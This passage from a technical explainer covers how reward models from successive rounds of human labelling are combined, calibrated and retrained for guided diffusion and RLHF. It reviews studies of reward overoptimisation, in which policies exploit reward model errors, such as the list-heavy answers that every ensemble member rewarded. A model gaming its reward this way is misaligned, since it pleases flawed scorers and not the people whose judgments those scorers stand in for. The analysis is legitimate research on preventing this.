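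However, the two log gradients can differ in length. A classifier typically computes a raw score $s$ and converts it to a probability $r = \sigma(s)$, which gives $\nabla \log r = (1-r)\nabla s$. The log gradient is therefore short when the classifier is confident that a sample is good. With $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_2 = 0.1$, the log gradient of the mean is $0.09\,\nabla s_1 + 0.09\,\nabla s_2$, while the second-round model alone gives $0.9\,\nabla s_2$. Averaging cuts the second-round model's correction to a tenth of its strength and adds an equally weighted gradient from the first-round model, which misses the defect. If $\nabla s_1$ and $\nabla s_2$ are equally long and point in opposite directions, they cancel.

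For the product, the log gradients simply add up:

$$\nabla \log (r_1 r_2) = \nabla \log r_1 + \nabla \log r_2 = 0.1\,\nabla s_1 + 0.9\,\nabla s_2.$$

Multiplying the two models' scores preserves the full correction but also strengthens guidance where the models agree. If both score a sample $r$, the product is $r^2$, which has the same effect as doubling the guidance strength $\lambda$. An experiment that compares the product with the mean at the same $\lambda$ therefore partly compares strong guidance with weak guidance. The geometric mean, $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, avoids this by halving the summed gradient.

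The table compares the defective structure with a sound one that both models score 0.9. The ratio shows how much rarer the defective structure would become relative to the sound one under exact reweighting with $\lambda = 1$.

| Rule | Defective structure | Sound structure | Ratio | Gradient at the defective structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | $0.09\,\nabla s_1 + 0.09\,\nabla s_2$ |
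| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | $0.05\,\nabla s_1 + 0.45\,\nabla s_2$ |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.11 | $0.1\,\nabla s_1 + 0.9\,\nabla s_2$ |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | $0.9\,\nabla s_2$ |

The mean has one technical advantage in the noisy steps, where guidance depends on the expected score of the finished sample. The expected mean of two scores equals the mean of their expected values, but products and minimums lack this property. Suppose half the structures that could emerge from a noisy picture score 1 with both models and the other half score 0 with both. The expected product is 0.5, but multiplying the two models' expected scores gives 0.25. Adding the gradients of two noise-trained classifiers therefore only approximates guidance by the product.

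### When to keep the first-round model

Now suppose the scores are reversed, with $r_1 = 0.1$ and $r_2 = 0.9$. There are two likely explanations. The structure may have an old defect that the second-round model no longer detects, in which case the low score is right. Or the structure may be sound, and the new labels have corrected the first-round model's false rejection.

The combination rules do not distinguish these two cases. Under the product and the minimum, new labels can lower a structure's score but never raise it above $r_1$, so these rules catch the forgotten defect but also preserve every false rejection from the first round. The mean gives 0.5 in both cases, which is too high for the defective structure and too low for the wrongly rejected one.

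Forgetting is most likely if developers trained the second-round model only on guided samples. The first-round model then has information that the second-round model lacks. If developers trained the second-round model on labels from both rounds, it has already used that information, and the main remaining reason to keep the first-round model is that averaging the two can cancel random errors. Developers can test for forgetting by setting aside some first-round labels and checking whether the second-round model gets more of them wrong than the first-round model did.

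The product makes more sense for models that detect different defects, because a structure is acceptable only if it passes every check. Kim and colleagues add the gradients for boundary defects and floating material for this reason. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect in language models, where summing suitably transformed rewards acts as a logical AND. The method beat the baseline even when the generator stayed close to its starting point and there was little overoptimisation to prevent, so the researchers attribute most of that gain to the AND effect.

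Two rounds of labels for the same defect are different, because both models estimate the same probability. If each gives a structure a 70% chance of being sound, multiplying them gives 49%, although neither model has any evidence that the structure is that bad. (Yoon and colleagues use a product for another purpose, when bad samples are rare.)

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested most of these options in a simulation. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters that followed instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the labellers. Each round had four steps:

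1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, starting from the same base model every time.
3. They combined it, or its training labels, with those of earlier rounds.
4. They trained a policy against the result for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$).

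They ran four rounds of each method, usually with eight random seeds, and measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions.

#### Pooling the labels

Pooling all labels worked best. Its advantage was clearest when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point, at a KL divergence of roughly 50 to 200. The ranking of the methods was already visible in the second round. Sampling a constant 1,000 comparisons from all rounds did slightly better than keeping only the newest 1,000. It made little difference whether the sampled comparisons repeated some instructions or covered each one exactly once.

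By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, so its advantage could come just from having more labels. The small gap between the two methods with 1,000 comparisons suggests that quantity mattered more than the mixture of old and new. This distinction matters little in practice to developers who pay people to label, because they have already bought the old labels and discarding them saves only computing time.

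The simulation also provides a fairly clean test of fresh labels. In the version that kept only the newest labels, the first-round and fourth-round reward models were each trained on 1,000 comparisons. The researchers then trained a policy against each reward model, from the same starting point, so the main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policy's stayed positive. Labels on a trained policy's outputs were more useful than the same number of labels on the initial policy's outputs. But this version had only four seeds, and like the comparisons with human labels, it does not separate the effect of match from the effect of generator quality.

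#### Combining the reward models

Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from all rounds by averaging their outputs, taking the minimum of their scores, or averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging outputs was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. Averaging weights performed about the same, apart from some differences at moderate KL divergence. Neither performed as well as a single model trained on the pooled labels.

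This result is notable because an ensemble of models from every round also uses all the labels. The researchers say its members learned from data with very different distributions, so each presumably used only its own round's 1,000 comparisons. Four small models that each learn from a quarter of the labels can all be inaccurate, and averaging them cannot recover a pattern that none had enough examples to learn.

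Every method improved with reward models of 160 million parameters. The mean and the minimum gained the most and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Two model sizes are too few to show whether combining outputs would outperform pooling at the reward model sizes developers use in practice.

#### The course over four rounds

Under the best settings, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round, but for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds.

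Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so the researchers also compared the whole distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the gold model. They rescaled both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)].$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are scores from the reward model, $v$ and $v'$ are scores from the gold model, and $k$ is a similarity that is highest for equal scores and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy is zero if the two distributions are identical. In every round it rose again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round. The discrepancy does not depend on which response received which score, so it could be zero for two models that rank responses differently.

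More rounds would not necessarily close the gap. The ideal end point is a "performatively stable" reward model, one that would stay the same if retrained on the outputs of the policy it produces. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem showing that repeated retraining converges to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. They point out that policy training generally violates this condition.

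#### Restarting the policy

Restarting the policy from its initial checkpoint each round was the safest choice. In the runs that continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had also become less varied, which limited later training.

A compromise starts each round partway between the last round's starting weights and its final weights:

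$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ continues from the latest policy. Interpolation improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but it remained worse than restarting and could not recover the runs that had overoptimised badly. However, restarting limits how far the policy can improve, since each round must repeat earlier progress.

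Guidance leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged, so each round starts from the same model. The runs that restarted the policy are therefore the closest match to guided diffusion. In both settings, the reward model has to score ordinary samples as well as heavily steered ones, which is another reason to keep the first-round labels.

### Ensembles trained on one dataset

Combining reward models from different rounds produced modest results. Several earlier studies found clear benefits from combining reward models, but they trained every model on the same labels.

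Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical comparisons labelled by a gold model. Only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data differed. The researchers compared the mean and the minimum with a rule that penalises disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k) - c \cdot \text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

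In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With the flipped labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the other two rules did not. A member that scores a bad response far too highly raises the mean, and the policy can exploit the error.

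In policy training, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

The variance penalty needs a different coefficient when the scores are probabilities. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16. With $c = 0.5$, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N sampling, the combined score would be 0.42, only slightly below the mean. Lowering it to 0.1 would require $c = 2.5$, and any value above about 3.1 would make the combined score negative, so its logarithm would be undefined.

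Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. Two of their three tasks used human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

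Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. On Reddit summaries, a large reward model scored the selected response higher than the original policy's 90.0% of the time with the more diverse ensemble, 87.3% with the less diverse one and 85.3% with a single model. Taking the mean of the members' scores worked about as well as using more conservative rules. Conservative rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task, which may partly explain why they made more difference for Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used a 44-million-parameter model.

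Even the diverse ensembles shared some errors. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the training comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Every ensemble member rewarded these habits, so no combination rule could detect the problem. Repeated labelling can help with such errors, because people would see the list-heavy answers and could mark them down.

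#### Averaging weights

Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model and averaged their parameters into one network. In summarisation, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with the averaged model to one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging more models also delayed the decline in quality.

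Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network, because training can store the same function in many different arrangements of weights. Averaging works here because fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model keeps the weights close together. Along the straight line between two such models' weights, measured accuracy was at least as high as a weighted average of the two models' accuracies. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

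When the weights are close enough, the averaged network's score is approximately the average of the individual raw scores, so weight averaging has the same weakness as the mean. For $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_2 = 0.1$, the raw scores are 2.2 and −2.2, which average to zero and again give a probability of 0.5. However, Ramé and colleagues find that each fine-tuning run memorises wrong labels in its own way, and that averaging the weights removes more of this memorisation than averaging the outputs does.

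Averaging weights would be risky for the fish pictures if developers trained each round's model separately from random weights. Averaging is more promising for the topology classifiers, since the second-round versions started from the first-round ones. Developers could measure the averaged network's accuracy on a few held-out labels before using it.

Output averaging takes fewer computing resources when a single network has several final layers, each producing its own score. In a simulation with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a network with three such layers achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate networks.

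### Why models from different rounds behave differently

Models trained on the same labels differ mostly by chance, so averaging them cancels part of their error. But the first-round model is systematically wrong about the samples that guidance found and people later labelled to correct it. When it disagrees with a later model on those samples, it is often because only the later model was trained on relevant examples.

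A simple calculation shows when averaging still helps. Suppose each model's score has a random error with variance $v$, independent of the other's, and the first-round model also has a systematic error $b$. The expected squared error of the mean is

$$\frac{b^2}{4} + \frac{v}{2},$$

compared with $v$ for the second-round model alone. Averaging is better only if $b^2 < 2v$. On ordinary samples, $b$ may be close to zero, and averaging then halves the error. For a defective structure that should score 0.1 but that the first-round model typically scores 0.9, $b = 0.8$, so $v$ would have to exceed 0.32. That is impossible for scores between 0 and 1, whose variance is at most 0.25. Averaging therefore helps where the first-round model was already reliable and hurts where the new labels had something to correct.

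Taking the minimum of the models' scores has the opposite problem, because it rejects a good sample if any one model does. If each of four models independently rejects 10% of good samples, the minimum rejects 34% of them. Real models share many of their errors, so the figure would be lower, but it can only grow as later rounds add models.

A more selective approach would give each reward model more weight when scoring samples like those it was trained on. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews some reward models that contain specialised sub-networks and weight them according to the prompt. Developers could weight reward models from different rounds in a similar way, for example by training a small classifier to tell first-round samples from guided ones. The classifier would need no human labels, because developers know which batch each sample came from.

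The differences between rounds might also explain why weight averaging helped Ramé and colleagues more than it helped Wolf and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues initialised the last layer carefully and averaged models trained on one dataset, whereas Wolf and colleagues gave each new reward model a randomly initialised last layer and averaged models whose training data differed greatly. The random initialisation and the differing data could each make the averaged network less accurate.

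### Putting scores on a common scale

Averages and minimums are meaningful only if the models' scores are comparable. Scores from comparison-based reward models are not directly comparable, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt happen to be three points lower than another's, the minimum will nearly always come from the lower-scoring model, regardless of the response's quality.

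Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,a) + R(x,b))^2\big].$$

The midpoint of a typical pair then scores about zero in every model. This works for models trained on the same pairs. For models trained on different rounds, it would introduce a new mismatch, because a typical fourth-round response is better than a typical first-round one but both would score about zero. A safer method is to have every model score the same reference response for each prompt and subtract that score from the model's other scores for that prompt.

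If one model's scores vary three times as much as another's, that model has three times the influence on the average. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation removes this difference. Wolf and colleagues rescale scores this way when comparing reward models with the gold model, but their ensemble formula averages the raw scores.

Developers should compute the mean and standard deviation for every model on one fixed set of samples. Standardising each model on its own round's samples would again give an average first-round response and an average fourth-round response the same score. Standardising separately for each prompt can also magnify trivial differences. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a group of four responses whose length rewards all lay between 0.61 and 0.76. Rescaling within the group gave these small differences a large weight,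 which the paper suggests is one reason the method performed worse.

Binary labels avoid the arbitrary constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on them can be combined without adjustment. This assumes that the models were trained on comparable samples. If each model is trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples, but these are selected from batches with very different shares of good ones, the models' scores will be on different scales.

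The fish pictures show how large the effect could be. In the unguided batch, 31.4% of images were good, compared with 82.2% in the first guided batch. Suppose developers trained one model on each batch, balanced to half good and half bad images. Balancing multiplies the odds that an image is good by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the batch's original share of good images. An image with a true 0.5 probability of being good would then score 0.69 with the first model and 0.18 with the second, even if both had learned perfectly. The pessimistic loss that Yoon and colleagues used would shift both scores further, but by the same amount in log-odds.

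Developers can undo the balancing by adding $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ (−0.78 for the first model and +1.53 for the second) to each model's log-odds. They can also label one small random batch and use it to recalibrate both models, which would correct other differences in scale too. Developers who pool the labels and train a single model need neither adjustment, but balancing or a pessimistic loss can still shift that model's scores away from true probabilities.

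## When labels are few

The fish experiment showed that after each successful round, labellers must view more samples to find the same number of bad ones. If a share $p$ of samples is bad, finding $k$ bad ones takes $k/p$ views on average, so finding 10 takes about 56 views at a failure rate of 17.8% but 455 at 2.2%.

If every round cuts the failure rate to a third, each round takes three times as many views as the one before, which is more than all earlier rounds combined. The first three rounds of fish labels took about 221 views, so a fourth round would take about twice that.

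The number of views needed to find $k$ bad images also varies more when the failure rate $p$ is low. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(1-p)}/p$, which is about 140 views for 10 bad images at a failure rate of 2.2%. At that rate, an annotator who stops after 100 views will find about two bad images on average, and none at all about one time in nine.

### The cost of checking the result

Measuring a low failure rate takes more labels than training does. Suppose 2% of a random sample of guided images are bad. The table gives 95% intervals for the true rate, using Wilson's formula because the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" interval would extend below zero for a sample of 100 images.

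| Images labelled | Bad images found | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.6% to 2.4% |

With 100 labels, a developer could hardly tell the second round of the fish experiment from the third. Even if none of the 100 images failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

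Yoon and colleagues judged 5,000 images for each fish failure rate. At one image per second, that would take about 83 minutes, compared with at most three minutes for all the training labels.

Developers can save some labelling by reusing evaluation labels in the next round of training. At a failure rate of 2.2%, labelling 500 guided images gives a usable estimate and about 11 new bad examples. The estimate applies to the old reward model, so later training does not bias it. But developers should fix the number of images in advance, because if they stop at the tenth bad image and divide 10 by the number viewed, the estimate will be about a tenth too high on average.

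### What a small classifier can learn by accident

Many different rules can separate 10 bad images from 10 good ones. An irrelevant property that half of all images have, such as a dark left edge, has only a 1 in 524,288 chance of separating the 20 images perfectly, but images have a vast number of such properties, and a network can combine them. A 128 × 128 colour image contains 49,152 pixel values, so even a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels on 20 such images, including labels assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training images is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise faces.

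Some misleading properties also accompany the defect for a reason rather than by chance. If most of the labelled faces belong to anglers standing by a lake, the classifier might learn to reject water. Guidance would then remove lakes but leave faces that appear against other backgrounds.

Something similar may have happened when Yoon and colleagues removed stock-photo watermarks from generated images of churches. The watermark consists of a logo, a web address and faint white lines. The researchers labelled an image bad only if it showed the logo or the address, but the lines became rarer too. The classifier may have learned to detect the lines, or the lines may have become rarer because the generator usually draws them together with the logo.

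Augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image as in the fish experiment, reduces the number of accidental rules. The alterations must leave the label correct. Yoon and colleagues rotated the fish pictures by up to 30 degrees, but handwritten sevens by only 20. Cropping a generated structure could cut off a support, and rotating it would require rotating the loads too. Augmentation also cannot replace variety, since 20 altered copies of one face still show only one person.

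Pretrained features also help when labels are few. For churches, bedrooms and pictures with unwanted text, the researchers started from ResNet18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer. Retraining the whole network worked better than training only the last layers. They describe pretraining as essential for these tasks. Pretraining might help less with TopoDiff, because engineering layouts look very different from photographs.

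Class weighting makes the classifier less likely to rate a sample as good, but it gives no information about which property defines the defect. It also strengthens guidance, which follows $(1-\hat r)\nabla s$, where $s$ is the raw score. A weight of $\alpha<1$ on good samples adds $\log\alpha$ to the raw score of a perfectly fitted model, which lowers $\hat r$ but leaves $\nabla s$ unchanged. For a sample that people would approve nine times in ten, the factor $1-\hat r$ is 0.10 without weighting and 0.85 with $\alpha=0.02$, the value used for the sevens. Guidance on that sample is therefore more than eight times as strong.

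### Five models for rare failures

When failures are already rare, the first batch contains few bad images. Yoon and colleagues therefore train five reward models, each on all the bad images and an equal number of good ones drawn at random with replacement. They multiply the five scores to get the final score, so one low score is enough to mark an image as suspect.

They compared the ensemble with one of its five models alone, and with a single model trained on the bad images and all the good ones drawn for the ensemble. The table shows the share of bad images for each. The last column shows the results with the addition of the more intensive sampling methods they also used for the fish.

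| Task | No guidance | One model, balanced | One model, pooled | Five models | Five models, intensive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens with a crossbar | 11.9% | 1.30% | 0.98% | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| Church watermarks | 11.4% | 3.02% | 3.84% | 1.36% | 0.76% |
| Broken bedrooms | 12.6% | 8.68% | 8.48% | 4.56% | 1.36% |
| Unwanted text | 23.7% | 7.10% | 7.95% | 3.86% | 1.24% |

Multiplying five scores strengthens guidance. To compensate, the researchers gave the single models five times the guidance weight in at least the first three tasks. Each figure comes from 2,500 images. The gap between the pooled model and the ensemble is more than five standard errors for churches but only about 1.5 for sevens, because there it amounts to roughly 25 bad images compared with 15.

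The ensemble can cancel chance patterns in the good images, because each model is trained on a different selection of them, but not in the bad images, which all five models share. If all 10 crossed sevens happen to slant to the left, all five models may learn to reject slanted digits.

The researchers decided against a second round because they estimated that it would take about 1,000 labels. That estimate is reasonable for sevens and churches, where the ensemble's failure rates imply that finding 10 bad images would require viewing about 1,700 and 740 images, respectively. For bedrooms and text, it would have required viewing only about 220 and 260, fewer than the 900 and 600 labelled in the first round. But the first round had already supplied 100 bad images for each of those two tasks, so 10 more might have changed little.

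The reverse arrangement, in which the models share scarce good images and draw different bad ones, did not work well when most images were bad. Yoon and colleagues recommend repeated rounds instead in that situation.

Developers who can't afford more labels can also filter the generated images, though this takes more computing time. In the bedroom task, discarding images with an average ensemble score below 0.8 left 2.30% bad, about half the rate under ordinary guidance. The filter accepted 55.8% of images, so about 1.8 images had to be generated for each one accepted.

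### Which samples to label

With a small budget, the choice of samples matters. An invented example shows what different rules would find. Two reward models score 1,000 guided structures:

- Both give 900 structures a score of about 0.95, and 40 of these are bad.
- Both give 60 structures a score of about 0.5, and 30 of these are bad.
- They disagree about the other 40, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 20 of these are bad.

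The table shows the expected finds from 40 labels.

| Rule | Bad structures that both models accept | Other bad structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Highest reward | 1.8 | 0 |
| Most uncertain (both near 0.5) | 0 | 20 |
| Largest disagreement | 0 | 20 |

Choosing the samples with the highest reward is barely better than choosing at random for finding bad structures that both models accept, because guidance has already pushed most samples to high scores. It helps more when scores in a batch vary widely. Choosing by uncertainty or disagreement finds many more bad structures, but none that both models confidently accept.

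Labelling a sample on which reward models disagree is usually more useful than labelling one on which they are uncertain. If two models both give a structure 0.5, it may be a borderline case that people would also split on, and more labels would not settle it. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, at least one is badly wrong, and a label shows which. This only works if the models make different mistakes, and five models trained on the same few bad samples may share many of them.

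The class weights also change which scores indicate uncertainty. With $\alpha=0.1$, a structure with an even chance of approval gets a score of 0.09 from a perfectly fitted model, so choosing structures with scores near 0.5 would select ones that are probably good.

The experimental evidence does not favour elaborate rules for choosing which samples to label. In the robot experiments by Singh and colleagues, querying uncertain images worked poorly, and Nahal and colleagues found that random choice among high-scoring molecules did as well as their information-based formula. Random samples also give a direct estimate of the failure rate. Developers who combine random and targeted selection can still estimate it by weighting each group's failure share by the group's size. In the example, they could label all 40 disputed structures and 60 random ones from the other 960. They would then multiply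 the failure share among the disputed structures by 40 and the share among the random ones by 960, add the results, and divide by 1,000.

### What picking the best response does to the reward

For comparisons, developers often draw $N$ responses and ask for the best, which they then pair with another response from the set. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the rejected response is a separate random draw from the generator. The ideal reward is then

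$$R(x,a) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(a\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(a\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the generator's distribution and $P_{\text{best}}$ is the distribution of the chosen responses. If no single response is common, this is approximately $(N-1)\log F(a)$ plus a constant, where $F(a)$ is the share of the generator's responses that are no better than $a$.

The learned reward therefore keeps the true ranking but depends only on rank. A response at the 99th percentile scores 0.68 above the median response when $N=2$, and 10.2 above it when $N=16$. The same KL penalty would therefore constrain a policy much less when $N=16$.

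The formula also gives a reason to label new samples. The scores of responses at the 90th and 99th percentiles differ by only $0.095(N-1)$, even if people see a large difference in quality. After policy training, many responses may fall between those percentiles, and comparing them with each other would spread out the top scores. Pairing the best response with the worst also widens this gap, to about $2.4(N-1)$ in the corresponding idealised version.

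The drawback of a large $N$ is that the chosen responses all come from the top of the range, so the data contains few comparisons between middling ones. In a synthetic task, Pukdee and colleagues found that a large $N$ worked better when there were few comparisons, but $N=2$ did as well or better with at least 8,192. In a test with real prompts and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 comparisons at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at $N=2$.

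That does not necessarily save human effort. The paper gives about $\log_2 N$ as the number of comparisons a knockout tournament needs to find the best of $N$, but this is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses has 15 matches, so 2,048 choices would take 30,720 pairwise judgements. Picking the best of 16 takes little effort only if people can compare all the candidates at a glance, as they might with small pictures.

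The researchers also varied which responses were available for comparison. On a safety dataset, adding lower-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This suggests that a batch containing only guided samples could weaken the reward model's ability to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. However, the test pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the result does not show what would happen on a steered generator's output.

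### Updating without new human labels

Several methods adapt a reward model to a changed policy using only the old human labels. The three in the table have published results over one or more updates.

| Method | Input besides the old comparisons | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRM | Unlabelled responses from the latest policy | Wins against the initial model, judged by people and GPT-4 |
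| Reward learning on policy | Unlabelled responses from the trained policy | Wins against an older OpenAI model, judged by people and AI models |
| Importance weighting | Probabilities of the old responses under the old and new policies | Wins against reference responses, judged by a gold reward model |

None of the three papers compares its method with a reward model retrained on new human labels.

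#### MetaRM

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, start from the observation that after policy training, a reward model gives different responses to the same prompt nearly equal scores. Each training step of MetaRM has three parts:

1. Temporarily change the reward model's parameters to increase the score differences between the new policy's responses.
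2. Compute the ordinary loss on old human comparisons with the changed parameters.
3. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original parameters.

This gives more influence to old comparisons that also help separate the new responses. But the new responses have no labels, so larger differences between them may favour the wrong one.

As judged by GPT-4, the policy's win rate on helpfulness rose from 39% to 62% and then 73% over three rounds, before falling to 67%. For summaries, it peaked at 78% in the fourth round and fell to 72% in the fifth. Each test used only 100 prompts, so either decline could be due to chance, but human judges also recorded a decline on both tasks. The rounds also included more policy training, so the reward model update alone does not explain the rise.

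#### Reward learning on policy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) tested two variants. One trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what several responses to a prompt have in common. The other, which did better, creates artificial comparisons. It draws 10 responses to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least five responses, it labels that group's highest-scoring response as better than a random response from outside the group.

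These artificial preferences agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also treats common answers as good ones, so if the policy makes the same mistake in most of its responses, the reward model learns to prefer that mistake.

Human judges preferred the resulting policy to the older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary policy training. With 805 prompts, the 2.3-point gap is about one standard error if the two tests are independent. Lang and colleagues also took the 55.1% figure from an earlier paper, so the judging conditions may have differed.

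#### Importance weighting

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old comparisons to imitate a dataset from the new policy. A pair of responses $a$ and $b$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b\mid x)}.$$

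Minimising the weighted loss gives the best reward model of its kind for the new policy's responses if data is unlimited, but a few pairs can dominate the loss when data is limited. The researchers therefore capped the ratio and raised it to the power 0.001. By their formula, no pair can have a weight above 1.003, and a pair that is now a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986.

When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise, one reweighting raised the win rate from 62.9% to 71.4%, and a second raised it to 73.6%. But they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method with one reweighting reached 68.6%. Most of the first gain therefore seems to come from letting the policy move further. Their own version of reward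 learning on policy reached 57.1% on this task, which was worse than ordinary policy training.

Both experiments used a gold model for all labels, so the researchers could have compared reweighting with fresh labels without human work, by having the gold model label some of the new policy's responses.

Importance weighting would help little when the reward model guiding a diffusion model is trained on only 20 labels. Under exact guidance, each sample's weight would be proportional to $\hat r^\lambda$, and a reward model that fits its training labels gives the bad samples low scores. At $\lambda=5$, a bad sample scored 0.1 would get a weight of 0.00001, compared with 0.59 for a good one scored 0.9. The bad samples would therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss. Weighting also could not add defects that are missing from the 20 labelled images.

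## Biased labels and errors that grow over rounds

So far, the main problem with human labels has been that there are too few. Labels can also be wrong, and whether collecting more helps depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose an annotator clicks the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the sample looks like. With enough labels, a reward model learns to score clearly good samples 0.9 and clearly bad ones 0.1. More generally, if annotators make random mistakes at rate $e$, the reward model converges to

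$$r'(x) = e + (1-2e)\,r(x)$$

instead of $r(x)$. The scores move closer together, but for $e < 0.5$ their order stays the same, and a sample that most people would approve still scores above 0.5. Extra labels therefore make the ranking more accurate.

If annotators never notice a particular defect, they approve every sample that has only this defect, and extra labels make the reward model more confident that the defect is acceptable. Extra labels don't correct the measured failure rate either. If 30% of samples are bad but annotators reject only 20%, then 100 labels give an estimate of about 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the estimate stays near 20%.

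### A defect that annotators miss

In a hypothetical set of 100 unguided structures, 70 are good, 20 have a visible defect and 10 have a defect that annotators miss. Guidance removes 90% of the structures with the visible defect and keeps all the others.

| | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 | 70 |
| Visible defect | 20 | 2 |
| Missed defect | 10 | 10 |
| Failure rate according to the labels | 20% | 2.4% |
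| True failure rate | 30% | 14.6% |
| Share with the missed defect | 10% | 12.2% |

Guidance has cut the labelled failure rate by 88% but the true rate by about half. Further rounds can remove the last two visible failures, which would bring the labelled rate to zero but leave the true rate at 12.5%.

New labels can even raise the true failure rate. A first-round reward model trained on few labels might happen to give structures with the missed defect a score of 0.6 because they look unusual. At $\lambda = 1$, guidance would then leave 6 of them instead of 10, and the true failure rate would be 10.3%. In the second round, annotators approve those 6, the reward model's score for the defect rises, and the true failure rate increases to 14.6%, even though the labelled failure rate falls slightly, from 2.6% to 2.4%.

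The missed defect spreads faster if annotators slightly prefer the samples that have it. Suppose the reward model scores these samples 0.99 and good ones 0.95. Guidance with $\lambda = 5$ then multiplies the ratio of defective to good samples by 1.23. Guided diffusion starts from the same generator each round, so the defect's share among these two groups rises only once, from 12.5% to 14.9%. If developers instead train a policy, start each round from the latest version and measure the KL penalty from there, the ratio is multiplied by 1.23 every round, and the defect's share would reach 28.6% after five rounds.

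### Outputs that make people judge worse

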